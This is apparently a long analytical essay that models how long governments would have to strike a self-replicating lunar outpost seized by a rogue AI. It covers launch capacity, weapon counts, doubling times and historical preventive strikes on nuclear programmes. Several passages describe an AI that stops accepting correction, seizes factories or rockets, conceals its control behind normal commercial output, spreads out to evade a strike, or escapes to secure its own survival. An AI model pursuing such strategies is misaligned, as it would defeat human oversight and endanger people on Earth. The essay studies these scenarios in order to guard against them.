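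Counting rockets gives a lower figure. According to that tally and the one for the previous month, *Falcon 9 летает всё реже, но это самая востребованная ракета октября* (2026), the world launched 17 Falcon 9s, 13 Chinese Long March rockets and four other large rockets of established types in October and November, an average of 17 a month. If each sent two or three weapons towards the Moon, they would deliver about 35 to 50 a month, or somewhat fewer, since some versions of Long March are small.

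Earth could therefore send roughly 100 to 250 weapons to the Moon in a three-month campaign, once it had built them. This assumes that every country with rockets joined in and launched nothing else, and that debris in orbit did not block the way. The United States made 24 of the 48 launches in those two months, so acting alone it might send half as many. The weapons would also have to wait somewhere until the last one was ready, or the first to arrive would warn the outpost months before the rest got there.

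The same rockets could send at most two-thirds as many weapons to the asteroids, and probably fewer after allowing for heavier stages. Chabot and colleagues' mission must gain about 4.5 kilometres a second after reaching low orbit, which raises the starting mass from 2.5 to almost four times the mass that arrives.

Starship could change these figures more than anything else in development. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* reports that Starship first completed an orbital flight in September 2026. On its fifteenth test flight, in November, the upper stage made 14 orbits and returned to its launch tower, but the booster came down in the sea because of a low-fuel alarm. *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (Wall, 2026) notes that SpaceX has not yet shown that it can quickly refly either stage.

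Musk's target is 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030. At 100 tonnes each, they would put a million tonnes a year in orbit, more than 300 times the present rate, and raise S by about eight doublings. One launch a week would add 5,200 tonnes a year, nearly tripling the world's total and raising S by about 1.4 doublings. Even weekly launches are a forecast, because at the end of 2026 Starship flies once every few months.

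SpaceX has also never refuelled a rocket in orbit, and the first test is due in early 2027. Jalopnik's *SpaceX Starship Will Need To Re-Fuel 22 Times In Space* reports that NASA's safety advisers expect a Starship Moon landing to require 22 refuelling flights, while Musk expects six to eight. The number matters a great deal if governments want to land people or robots to retake an outpost, but less if they want to send weapons, because a Starship could release smaller craft in low orbit that then flew to the Moon on their own engines. Musk hopes to reach two launches a week by the end of 2027. At that rate, launching the fuel storage tanker and 22 refuelling flights would take about three months for a single landing.

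### What nobody knows about the weapons

Whatever Earth launched would have to work the first time against a kind of target nobody has attacked. A one-tonne object falling onto the Moon hits the ground at 2.4 kilometres a second or more. At that minimum speed, it releases as much energy as about 0.7 tonnes of TNT, which could wreck a building but not a complex hundreds of metres across. A 100-kiloton nuclear device releases about 140,000 times as much. The number of weapons needed per site therefore depends heavily on whether the hundreds of weapons in S are nuclear.

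Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon on the Moon or an asteroid. Without air there is no blast wave, so much of the destruction people associate with nuclear weapons would not occur. Damage would come from radiation and heat, and from shock through the ground if the device exploded on or below the surface. It is unclear how far the damage would reach through loose, dry lunar soil, or how well machines built for hard radiation would survive it.

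Plans against asteroids depend heavily on knowing the target. Futurism's *Tactical Strike* describes a study of how to stop 2024 YR4 while a lunar collision still seemed possible. Estimates of its mass ran from about 33,000 to 900,000 tonnes, which made it practically impossible to plan a mission like DART to nudge it aside. The team proposed breaking it up instead, for example with two 100-kiloton nuclear devices. The second device was a spare, even though the target was a small rock that would not defend itself.

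In the 2019 exercise, six spacecraft set out to ram the asteroid. One was lost at launch, two broke down on the way and three arrived. The scenario was fictional, but people who plan such missions wrote it. If the weapons sent against an outpost also failed half the time, 200 would be enough for 20 sites instead of 50, even if the outpost had hardened none of them.

Only tests would narrow these uncertainties, and international law restricts testing. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in space, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit and on the Moon. Under present law, a standing nuclear force would have to stay on Earth, untested against its intended targets. Governments could test non-nuclear weapons on empty lunar ground, which would at least show how reliably they arrive.

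### If Earth's capacity grows too

So far S has been a fixed number, but Earth could build more rockets and weapons while the outpost builds more sites. Suppose Earth's capacity starts at S and doubles every E years. A strike then succeeds for as long as w · N0 · 2^(t/T) is no more than S · 2^(t/E), where t is the time of arrival. Taking logarithms and rearranging, the window closes after

log2(S/(w · N0)) / (1/T − 1/E)

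years. If Earth could at first destroy 64 times as many sites as the outpost has, and the outpost doubles yearly, the window closes after six years when Earth's capacity stands still. It closes after 12 years if Earth's capacity doubles every two years. If E is no longer than T, it never closes, because Earth's lead never shrinks.

The formula can also estimate when a government that missed its first chance to destroy a slow-growing outpost might get another. Suppose an outpost doubled in size every five years, and destroying it already required four times as many weapons as Earth had. If Earth's capacity doubled every two years, it would catch up in 2/(1/2 − 1/5), or about 6.7, years.

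Weapons do not multiply in flight, though, so a long flight leaves Earth less time to act than the formula suggests. With the same 64-fold margin, and doubling times of one year for the outpost and two years for Earth, a one-year flight means the last launch that can succeed leaves in year 10 and arrives in year 11, a year before the formula's date.

Recent history gives two very different values of E. SpaceX launched 25 times in 2020, according to Space Daily's *On 18 August, SpaceX logged its 100th launch of 2026* (2026), and IBTimes UK counts 165 Falcon 9 launches in 2025, so the number of launches doubled about every 22 months. But 100 launches by 18 August put SpaceX on pace for only about 160 in 2026, and the world total for the first 11 months of 2026 was four launches lower than in 2025. Earth's launch capacity is therefore hardly growing at the moment, although Starship might restart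 the growth.

A determined government could also convert industry that now makes other things. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, which is four doublings in four years without AI. Such growth ends when no industry is left to convert, but Earth would start from a very large base. The world makes almost two billion tonnes of steel a year, and a 100-tonne outpost would need about 24 doublings to weigh as much.

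Very little of that industry can make rockets now, and conversion takes time. The American build-up began before the country entered the war, and the factories were making a kind of product that engineers already understood. A government that had already designed its weapons and tested a few could mass-produce them much sooner than one that had to design them first. Early spending on designs may save more time than spending the same money on a larger stock.

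### Whether Earth would be decided first

An AI able to run self-replicating industry on the Moon could presumably also run it on Earth, where it would have air, water and existing suppliers. Other people with similar systems could do the same, and they would have little reason to wait while a competitor doubled its economy every year. Earth's industry should therefore start growing rapidly at about the same time as the outpost's, or earlier. On Binder's estimates, E could then be about one year, close to the best single guess for a mature outpost's T. If humans controlled that industry, the window for destroying the outpost might stay open for a very long time.

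Tom Davidson, co-author of *The Industrial Explosion*, guesses that there is so much room for growth on Earth that whoever grew fastest would gain a decisive advantage without going to space. In that case, it is unclear how much a contest in space would add. The person who proposed the mining disguise was less sure, giving about a 70% chance that the long-term future would be decided on Earth and about a 30% chance that it would be decided by control of the Sun's energy.

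Davidson also describes obstacles to one company outgrowing everyone else. The company would need the cooperation of firms such as ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and those firms could demand a large share of the gains or wait for a rival AI. Others reply that a company with a long enough lead could buy out the suppliers, or copy or steal their work. The disagreement is largely about how long the lead would last and how quickly robots could build factories. A long lead and fast-building robots together would make Davidson's conclusion much more likely.

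Industrial growth on Earth helps people there only if they control the industry, and a rogue AI might control it instead. The AI could have been running the factories when it stopped accepting correction, or copies of it could be running both the factories and the outpost. If an AI took over SpaceX's rockets along with an outpost, Earth would lose about four-fifths of its launch capacity at once, which would have the same effect as about 2.3 doublings of the outpost.

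People could keep some industry out of the AI's reach by running it with older AI systems they trusted, but that industry would probably grow more slowly. E would then be longer than T when the difference mattered most. People would also have to be confident that the trusted systems were not working with the rogue one.

If the AI had seized its outpost and held little else, Earth's industry would be vastly larger than the AI's, and Earth's main problem would be turning that industry into weapons in time. If the AI had founded the outpost using its own factories and rockets, Davidson is probably right that the struggle on Earth would come first.

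## Working out the closing date with numbers

Suppose the AI controls the outpost and little else, so people still run Earth's rockets and factories. Earth can send 200 weapons in one campaign, which is near the upper end of what today's rockets could deliver to the Moon in three months. Destroying a site takes four weapons, and the outpost starts with one site. The weapons arrive three years after the decision to strike, because nobody has built any in advance.

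At four per site, 200 weapons can destroy 50 sites. One site becomes 50 after log2(50), or about 5.64, doublings, so the latest decision date in years after the founding is

t = 5.64 · T − 3

If the number of sites doubles every five years, people have about 25 years to decide. If it doubles every year, they have 2.6 years to notice the outpost and agree to fire. If it doubles every month, the outpost reaches 50 sites within six months, and people would have to decide about 2.5 years before it was founded, so only a force that already existed could act.

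The table changes one input at a time. Each figure is the latest decision date, in years after the founding or, in the last row, after the seizure. Negative figures are dates before that event.

| Change from the base case | Doubling every 5 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 2.6 | −2.5 |
| Weapons are ready and arrive in 3 months | 28.0 | 5.4 | 0.2 |
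| Earth has 2,000 weapons | 41.8 | 6.0 | −2.3 |
| Earth's capacity doubles every 2 years | never closes | 8.3 | −2.5 |
| Each site needs 23 weapons | 12.6 | 0.1 | −2.7 |
| T halves after every third doubling | 18.6 | 1.3 | −2.6 |
| The AI seizes 20 sites | 3.6 | −1.7 | −2.9 |

A standing force that can arrive in three months makes the closing date 2.75 years later, whatever the doubling time. If the outpost doubles every month, people then have about 2.6 months to do everything that comes before the order to fire. A government might manage that with surveillance and a rehearsed plan, but almost certainly not without them.

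In practice, having ten times as many weapons would gain slightly less time than the table shows, because sending four to each of 500 sites would have only about a 0.45 chance of destroying them all. Sending five to each of 400 sites would raise that chance to about 0.88 but, if the outpost doubles yearly, would cut the gain from 3.3 years to three.

The 8.3-year date for a growing Earth assumes that factories keep adding weapons for the three years after the decision, as they could for a strike on the Moon. If the weapons spent those years in flight, the latest date would be 5.3 years after the founding.

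The last row leaves people the least time. An outpost with 20 sites is only 1.3 doublings short of 50, so even if it doubled every five years, people would have 3.6 years instead of 25. If an outpost doubled yearly, an unprepared Earth could destroy it only if it had six sites or fewer when seized, and with six sites, people would have to decide within about three weeks. With weapons ready, they would have 13 months to act against 20 sites. But if each of those 20 sites needed 23 weapons, destroying them on the day of the seizure would take 460, and Earth has 200.

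### Which inputs matter most

The doubling time affects the closing date most. Changing it from five years to one month moves the base-case date by almost 28 years. For an outpost that doubles yearly, no other change in the table moves the date by more than six years.

The doubling time also determines which of the other inputs is worth improving. Doubling the number of weapons delays the closing date by one doubling time, as does cutting the response time by that amount. If the outpost doubles every five years, doubling the arsenal by adding 200 weapons delays the date by five years, more than eliminating the three-year response time would. The same 200 weapons delay it by only a month if the outpost doubles monthly.

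A government that didn't know T and could make only one improvement should therefore probably shorten its response time. The government would still have decades to build more weapons if growth were slow, and no realistic number of extra weapons would make up for a three-year delay if growth were fast.

With a three-year response, the latest decision date falls before the founding whenever T is shorter than about 6.4 months. Published estimates of T fall above and below that figure, and estimates can differ widely even for the same machines. In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), Turyshev, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, recalculated the output of the 7.7-tonne starting set that Metzger and colleagues designed for the Moon. Assuming the original study's slow printers, its shorter working time, and a failed inspection for one part in five, the calculated output fell from 24.5 tonnes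 a year to 2.24.

The set would need nine months to make its 19-tonne replacement at the higher output and 8.6 years at the lower. If we treat those times as doubling times, the latest decision date is 1.4 years after the founding at the higher output and about 45 years after it at the lower. Turyshev assumed the failure rate, since nobody has printed machine parts on the Moon.

Even 8.6 years may be too short, because it ignores wear. If lunar machines lasted less than 8.6 years on average, the slow version of the set would shrink and the window would never close.

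The next table gives the base-case date for other published values of T.

| Source of the doubling time | T | Latest decision date, years after founding |
|---|---|---|
| Turyshev's lowest output for the lunar starting set | 8.6 years | 45 |
| The same set with slow printers, working 70% of the time | 4 years | 20 |
| Binder, automated Earth economy reinvesting half its output | 20 months | 6.4 |
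| Binder, the same economy reinvesting everything | 1 year | 2.6 |
| Metzger and colleagues, lunar industry that makes everything itself | 7.6 months | 0.6 |
| Ellery's assumed six-month generation | 3.8 months | −1.2 |
| An engineer's miniature machine shop | 5 weeks | −2.5 |

The short values have some support from writing about Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that robots could work around five times the hours of a full-time employee, and that their number might double within months even if they paid for their own growth. It also notes that not all of their income would be reinvested. Like the other estimates for Earth, this is weak evidence about an outpost.

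A real outpost would probably double faster as it grew, and so move down the table. Suppose its first two doublings took five years each, while it was still learning to use lunar materials, and the rest took one year each. It would have four sites after ten years, and the latest decision date would come 10.6 years after the founding. After a decade of slow, unthreatening growth, people would have less than eight months to recognise the change and act.

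### Mistakes that move the date

An easy mistake is to plan against the number of sites that exist today. If an outpost that doubles yearly has 50 sites on the day of the decision, it will have 400 when the weapons arrive three years later. Two hundred weapons, sent one to a site, would destroy about 160 sites and set the outpost back by nine months. To destroy the whole outpost with 200 weapons, planners would have to decide by the time it has six sites. A plan makes this mistake if it uses the same number of weapons whether they take three days or three years to arrive.

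Mistaking a setback for destruction is harder to catch, because the people who do it may be reporting a real success. Suppose a strike on 50 sites leaves three. Officials could truthfully announce that they had destroyed 94% of the outpost. But if the outpost doubles yearly, it will have 50 sites again in about four years, and a second strike would take three years to arrive. The government therefore has about 13 months to find the survivors, decide again and replace all 200 weapons. A plan probably contains this mistake if it gives the share of the outpost that a strike would destroy but not the chance of destroying every seed, and sets nothing aside for a second campaign.

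Planners could also mistakenly apply a growth rate from Earth to an outpost on the Moon. If they assumed that the outpost doubled every year, like Binder's automated economy, when it took five years to double, they would think the window for destroying it closed after 2.6 years instead of 25. They might then rush to strike, or give up on a strike that would still have worked.

Today's growth rates on Earth can mislead planners in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average, and that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gearing used in robot joints, currently limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year. Planners who used three years as T would put the latest decision date almost 14 years after the founding. If the outpost actually doubled yearly, that would be 11 years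 too late. Comparing the forecast with photographs would reveal either error. After five years, the outpost should have 32 times its original machinery if it doubles every year, but only twice as much if it doubles every five years.

Finally, planners may assume that they know where every site is. In the base case, the chance of destroying all 50 sites falls from 0.92 to about 0.56 if the attacker has only a 0.99 chance of having found each one. Planners make this mistake when they don't estimate how many sites their target list is missing, and a new survey that keeps finding unlisted sites confirms it.

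### Signs that the window is closing

Nobody could measure an outpost's doubling time directly, but observers could look for changes that bring the closing date nearer. The most useful is a fall in the share of parts that come from Earth. In the fast version of Metzger and colleagues' plan, the share of their own electronics that lunar factories make rises from 90% to 100% in six years.

The share of electronics made locally matters more than the tonnage imported. Suppose the industry needs 10 tonnes of electronics at the start of those six years, and that this need doubles every year. If the local share rose every two years, from 90% to 95%, 99% and then 100%, imports would go from 1 tonne to 2, then 1.6, then none. Cargo manifests alone would show fairly steady trade until it stopped.

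Turyshev recommends tracking imports by type of part, because an outpost that makes most of its own mass can still depend completely on Earth for a few electronics, seals or catalysts. A missed delivery would be a useful test of whether the outpost still needs Earth. By Turyshev's reasoning, if it keeps working but doesn't replace its worn-out machines and refill its stores, it has shown only that it can last that long without supplies. If it did both, it would probably no longer need Earth.

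The amount of soil an outpost digs would be another clue to how close it is to independence. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) calculates how much lunar soil a factory must process for each kilogram it makes. A factory that supplies more than 90% of its own materials needs between 2 and 14 kg. One that supplies all of them needs 45 kg if its designers use only 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 kg if they use the 84 elements found in American industry. Copying a 100-tonne factory would therefore take at most 1,400 tonnes of soil at just over 90% self-supply, but between 4,500 and nearly 300,000 tonnes at full independence. An outpost that began digging many times more soil without building more machines might be trying to make its last few imports itself. Cargo arriving from an asteroid could mean the same, since *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*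 relies on asteroid material to complete a lunar factory's supplies.

A second site that could rebuild the first would be a more urgent sign. The 1980 NASA team drew up eleven questions for judging whether a factory can copy itself. They cover assembling machines and subassemblies, shaping parts, extracting materials, mining, transport, inspection, storage, repair, computing and power. For each, the team asked whether the factory can do the job at all, whether it can do enough of it and whether it can do it fast enough. Ellery's *Are self replicating machines feasible* adds that the factory must make all the tools it uses to make its parts.

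Outsiders could seldom answer all of these questions, but they could watch what happened when shipments between the two sites stopped. If the newer site kept adding machinery for longer than its stores would allow, they would have to count it as a seed. The time left to act would then depend on the doubling time, T. If the outpost doubled yearly, an unprepared Earth could still act when there were six sites. If it doubled every 7.6 months, the limit would be fewer than two sites, so when outsiders found a second seed, it would just have become too late to act.

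An outpost may send craft to other bodies before it is fully independent. Metzger and colleagues place shipyards and a stockpile for six cargo craft in the fifth generation, one generation before lunar industry makes everything itself. People could see the shipyards and the large store of propellant before anything left.

Responding to a single departure could use up much of Earth's arsenal. Suppose a seed lands on a near-Earth asteroid and Earth decides to strike that day. The weapons take three years to build and, on one of the longer routes, 20 months to arrive. If the number of sites doubled every year, there would be about 25 by then. Destroying them would take half of Earth's 200 weapons and leave the sites on the Moon intact.

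The number of people steering the robots would also help in estimating the closing date. Metzger and colleagues expect operators on Earth to control most of the work through the third generation and to supervise only loosely by the fifth. While an outpost still needs those operators, a company can stop it by sending them home.

A successful company would show most of the same signs, since its investors hope for fewer imports, more factories and flights to the asteroids. The signs therefore indicate how much time is left but are weak evidence of who is in control. A fall in exports would be harder to explain as ordinary success. On Binder's figures, an economy doubles in 12 months if it reinvests everything and in 20 if it reinvests half. An AI that seized a commercial outpost could similarly speed up the outpost's growth by no longer making satellites for customers. If deliveries to customers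 fell while the outpost's power use kept rising, its owner should have to explain where the output was going.

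## Judging whether a threat to strike would be believed and carried out

A government might see every sign that an outpost will soon be too large to destroy and still not strike. It would first have to decide that a strike was worthwhile, and its threat would not deter anyone who doubted it would ever do so. Governments have had to decide before whether to strike while they still could, mostly over other countries' nuclear programmes.

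### Why a closing window pushes governments to act early

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there is nearly always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fail to reach one. One of his answers is that the settlement may rest on a promise nobody can enforce. A state that is growing stronger can offer its rival generous terms today, but it can demand better terms for itself once it has grown. The rival may therefore prefer to fight while its chances are good, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

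Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition for when this happens. Suppose a war destroys a fraction d of whatever the two sides are fighting over, and the declining side's chance of winning will fall by Δ if it waits. If both sides care about the future nearly as much as the present, the declining side prefers to fight now when

Δ · (1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough to make fighting attractive.

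Earth's chance of destroying an outpost could fall much further than that. In the earlier example, 200 weapons had a 0.92 chance of destroying 50 sites and a 0.02 chance of destroying 100, so waiting while the outpost doubles once more would lower the chance by 90 percentage points. By Powell's condition, a government should then strike when the outpost has 50 sites, even if the strike destroyed almost half of everything at stake (0.9/1.9 ≈ 0.47). The comparison is loose because the loser in Powell's model loses everything, whereas a government that waits too long loses only the ability to destroy the outpost and may never suffer for it.

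Powell finds that bargaining fails when the shift in power is both large and rapid. If an outpost doubles in size every five years, its owner and a worried government have five years to negotiate while the odds of a successful strike fall, but they have only a month if it doubles every month.

According to Powell, war can also occur without a sudden shift in power, because deterring a rival forever may cost more than eliminating it once. To remain able to destroy an outpost that doubles in size every year, Earth would have to double its strike capacity every year. If weapons got no cheaper, a force that cost $10 billion at the start would have to grow into one worth about $10 trillion after ten years, and a single strike would look much cheaper.

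### Why governments would still hesitate

An outpost is easiest to strike while it is small, but that is also when the evidence for striking it is weakest. Observers could tell very little from six machines on the Moon about who controls them or what they are for, and by the time the evidence is good there may be a hundred sites.

A strike achieves its purpose only if a rogue AI controls the outpost and the weapons destroy every site. The table shows the product of these two chances. The government's estimates of the first are invented for illustration, and the chances of destroying every site are the earlier figures for 200 weapons.

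| Sites when the weapons arrive | Government's belief that a rogue AI is in control | Chance of destroying every site | Chance that the strike removes a real threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.3 | 0.9999 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A government that wanted better than even odds could strike only during a short period, when the outpost had around 50 sites, and one that insisted on much better odds would never strike.

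An unprepared government is worse off than the table suggests. If its weapons take three years to arrive and the outpost doubles every year, it must decide whether to strike when there are six sites, on whatever evidence it has then. If the outpost is on the Moon, the government can partly avoid this problem, because building the weapons takes nearly all of the three years. It could order them on weak evidence and wait for better evidence before firing. For an asteroid, much of the delay is flight time, so the government would have to launch before it was sure and keep the option of diverting the weapons.

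Better evidence doesn't always make war less likely. Powell points out that Britain made concessions in the 1930s while it was unsure what would satisfy Hitler. It fought once it was confident that nothing it was willing to give would satisfy him, and by then Germany was much stronger.

### China, 1963–64

President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s, according to one of his advisers. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what his government considered doing about it. One official remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear facilities.

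In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese nuclear programme, or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was not interested, and remarked that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. His lack of interest mattered because the American military chiefs had advised in April that Soviet cooperation could decide whether China escalated or gave in.

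The administration then considered acting without the Soviet Union. In September it discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men to the plant at Baotou without the Chinese shooting them down. By December the military chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing, but it required many flights, which probably explains why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack.

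In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, finished the first detailed civilian study of an attack on China's nuclear facilities. He warned that American intelligence might not have found all the targets. Even a successful attack would only delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground behind stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson's earlier work had already weakened the case for attacking by arguing that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could hit China and China could not hit back.

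Johnson's doubt about the targets was justified. American analysts assumed that China was making a plutonium bomb and suspected that the reactor was at Baotou, but the first bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which a raid on Baotou alone would have missed. Johnson thought the Chinese might never be able to finish the Lanzhou plant, but it had produced its first satisfactory bomb material three months before his study.

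Intelligence analysts also misjudged the timing. In late August 1964 they concluded from satellite photographs that the test site could be ready in two months, but they did not expect a test before the end of the year. China exploded its bomb on 16 October. By then President Lyndon Johnson, who was campaigning for election, had chosen to avoid a confrontation.

Officials were most in favor of force in 1963, when they knew least. Support for an attack weakened once someone worked through the consequences, although McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, remained attracted to it. Officials would probably respond to an outpost in the same way, with alarm first and then analysis and doubt. Johnson's study of an attack took about seven months, and an outpost that doubled yearly would grow by about half in that time.

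### Iraq and Iran

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it had started operating. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts admirers' claim that the raid kept nuclear weapons out of Saddam Hussein's hands, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed then stopped the programme. The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a strike can drive a programme underground and leave the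 attacker with a false sense of security.

Syria is a stronger case for striking. Israel destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007, and no evidence has emerged that Syria tried to rebuild it. But in the opinion article *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (2025), Brahma Chellaney says the strike delayed Syria's ambitions without ending them.

The Iranian case comes closest to having a latest decision date. In early 2012 Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, warned that Iran was about to enter a "zone of immunity". He meant that Iran would soon have so much of its enrichment equipment in the Fordow plant, deep inside a mountain, that an Israeli attack could no longer stop the programme. The deadline for a strike depended on how well the equipment was protected, whatever the number of sites.

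Israel did not attack then. Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2015, the United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran afterwards enriched uranium far beyond the limits. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. On 22 June American bombers dropped fourteen of the heaviest bunker-busting bombs in existence on Fordow and another plant. Barak had expected Israel to lose its chance to attack, but a country with heavier bombs was still able to attack the plants thirteen years later.

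The date after which an outpost would be too large to destroy depends on the attacker. A country that could send 25 weapons to the Moon would lose the ability to destroy the outpost three size doublings earlier than a country that could send 200. The weaker country might press its stronger allies to strike before they saw any need to, or strike alone with too few weapons to destroy the whole outpost.

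The attackers did not know afterwards how much they had achieved. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was up to two years. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and at the end of 2025 inspectors still could not verify where the material was. The attackers had wrecked large, visible installations but could not say what had happened to the uranium, which is comparable to an outpost's seed.

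Before the attack, *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* (Messmer, 2024) cited Osirak as a warning. Chellaney predicted during the first week that the campaign might make an Iranian bomb inevitable, which the following months could neither confirm nor refute. Years before the strikes, Braut-Hegghammer had asked what an attacker would do with the time gained by a strike. The choices would be more strikes, containment or regime change, and all three had gone badly in Iraq.

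### Which targets governments choose

States rarely attack nuclear facilities, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, which surveys cases in which states bombed such facilities or considered it. In an earlier statistical study of cases from 1941 to 2000, Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that states were more likely to attack, or to consider attacking, when they had recently fought the target, when its government was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policies diverged. In a second paper, they found that some attacks had delayed the target's programme.

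If governments treated outposts the same way, they would be more likely to strike an enemy's outpost than a dangerous one. A factory owned by a company from a friendly country would meet none of the three conditions even if a rogue AI had taken it over, while a hostile autocracy's factory might meet all three with its engineers still fully in control.

### Where the comparison fails

Any sites of an outpost that survived a strike would keep copying themselves, which a bomb programme cannot do. After the strike on Osirak, Iraq needed a decade of work by thousands of people to approach a bomb. If one in 50 of an outpost's sites survived and the number doubled every year, the outpost would be back to its old size in under six years, and six years after that it would be 64 times as large.

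The best argument for leaving China alone doesn't apply to an AI outpost that may keep growing. Robert Johnson recommended patience because he expected China's arsenal to stay small beside America's. A government could tolerate a small outpost for the same reason, but only if it had grounds to think the outpost would stay small.

Nobody lives on the Moon, so a strike on an unstaffed factory there would kill no one, contaminate no city and leave no population with a grievance. Domestic opposition and pressure to retaliate should therefore be weaker than for a strike on Earth. Astronauts at a nearby base would remove much of this advantage.

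A government whose nuclear programme is struck may also learn from the attack and try harder. Similarly, a company whose factory had been behaving normally might respond to a mistaken strike by building its next one underground. A rogue AI would presumably already be growing as fast as it could, so a strike could not add much to its motivation, but it could still change how the AI built.

### Who could order a strike

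An outpost seized by an AI would probably still have a legal owner. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the country that registered a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments are responsible for what their companies do in space. If an American company lost control of a lunar factory, the US government could order a strike on American property. The owner might sue, but no foreign government would have lost anything.

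The same strike on a Chinese factory would be an attack on China, unless China agreed to it. The United Nations Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack, or with the Security Council's permission, and a factory that has not been used in an attack gives little ground for either. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto permission. The Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor, with the United States voting in favour.

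The home government would have the clearest authority to strike an outpost and perhaps the least desire to do so. Its own company, investors and reputation would be at stake, and the company would be telling government officials that engineers had the problem under control. A rival government would be quicker to suspect the worst but would risk a war by acting on that suspicion. Striking an outpost that an AI had founded in secret might be legally simpler, since nobody would claim it, though some country would still have launched the machines.

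Attacking an outpost would be even harder to justify if it supplied satellites that businesses on Earth depended on, because the economic loss from destroying it would rise each time its output doubled. The earlier table left out this loss. Including it would shorten the period in which a strike looked worthwhile, and a patient AI that had seized a profitable factory would have good reason to keep its customers happy until that period ended.

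A strike is still possible, but these obstacles make a general threat to strike hard to believe. A government could make the threat more believable by deciding beforehand what would count as loss of control and getting the other spacefaring countries to accept that definition. It would then be carrying out an agreed rule instead of having to win an argument about one factory while the factory grew.

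### Whether a rogue AI could be deterred

A threat deters someone only if they stand to lose something they value, believe the threat would be carried out if they defied it, and believe they would be spared if they complied. A rogue AI might not meet one or more of these conditions.

An AI would probably value its own survival, at least as a means to its other goals. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, describes an AI that wants to preserve its goals but cannot be sure that a more capable successor would share them. Designing the successor is too risky, so the AI escapes and tries to secure its own existence. Such an AI would care about a threat to an outpost that kept it running.

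An AI with copies on Earth or in orbit could survive the loss of the outpost. An AI might also not care much about being destroyed if what it wanted would continue without it, such as a process it had already started. People would need to know whether either was true of the AI they faced, and its own statements would be poor evidence, since it would gain by misleading them.

The condition about being spared is harder to satisfy. Fearon compares states that can win by striking first to two gunslingers, each of whom would rather live in peace than fight a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. Repeated dealings often help people cooperate elsewhere, but they don't help here because the one betrayed is dead and cannot punish the other. People could promise to leave a rogue AI's outpost alone if it stopped at ten sites, but the AI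 would know that they would be safer destroying it anyway, and they would know that it could resume building whenever their attention lapsed.

A bargain limiting the outpost's size would not have to depend on trust if the outpost could not make its own chips. It could not secretly exceed the limit, and people could cut off its supplies without attacking it. This would work only until the outpost no longer needed those supplies.

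A public threat might also make the outpost harder to destroy. Without one, an AI could reasonably keep its machines together, because a single complex grows faster. If the threat persuaded it to spread the 10,000-tonne complex described earlier over 100 sites, the number of weapons needed would rise from 28 to 400, and the attacker would lose the equivalent of log2(400/28), or about 3.8, doublings. Spreading out would also slow the outpost's growth, which would give the attacker some time back, but probably not nearly enough to offset the loss.

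A government can announce that it would strike an AI outpost and hope to deter, or keep quiet and preserve the chance of catching the outpost in one place. If an AI already controls the outpost, silence looks better, because a threat is unlikely to deter the AI and could prompt it to spread out, making it harder to destroy. Before an AI takes control, a public threat might make the companies and governments that build outposts more careful, since they value their property and would risk losing any factory they could not show they controlled, provided the threat was credible.

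### Retaliation

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that expanding into space increases the danger to people on Earth, because the abilities it requires can also be used as weapons. His best-known example is asteroid deflection. Anyone who can push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth can in principle push another onto one. Deudney was writing about human settlers and governments, but the argument also applies to an AI outpost.

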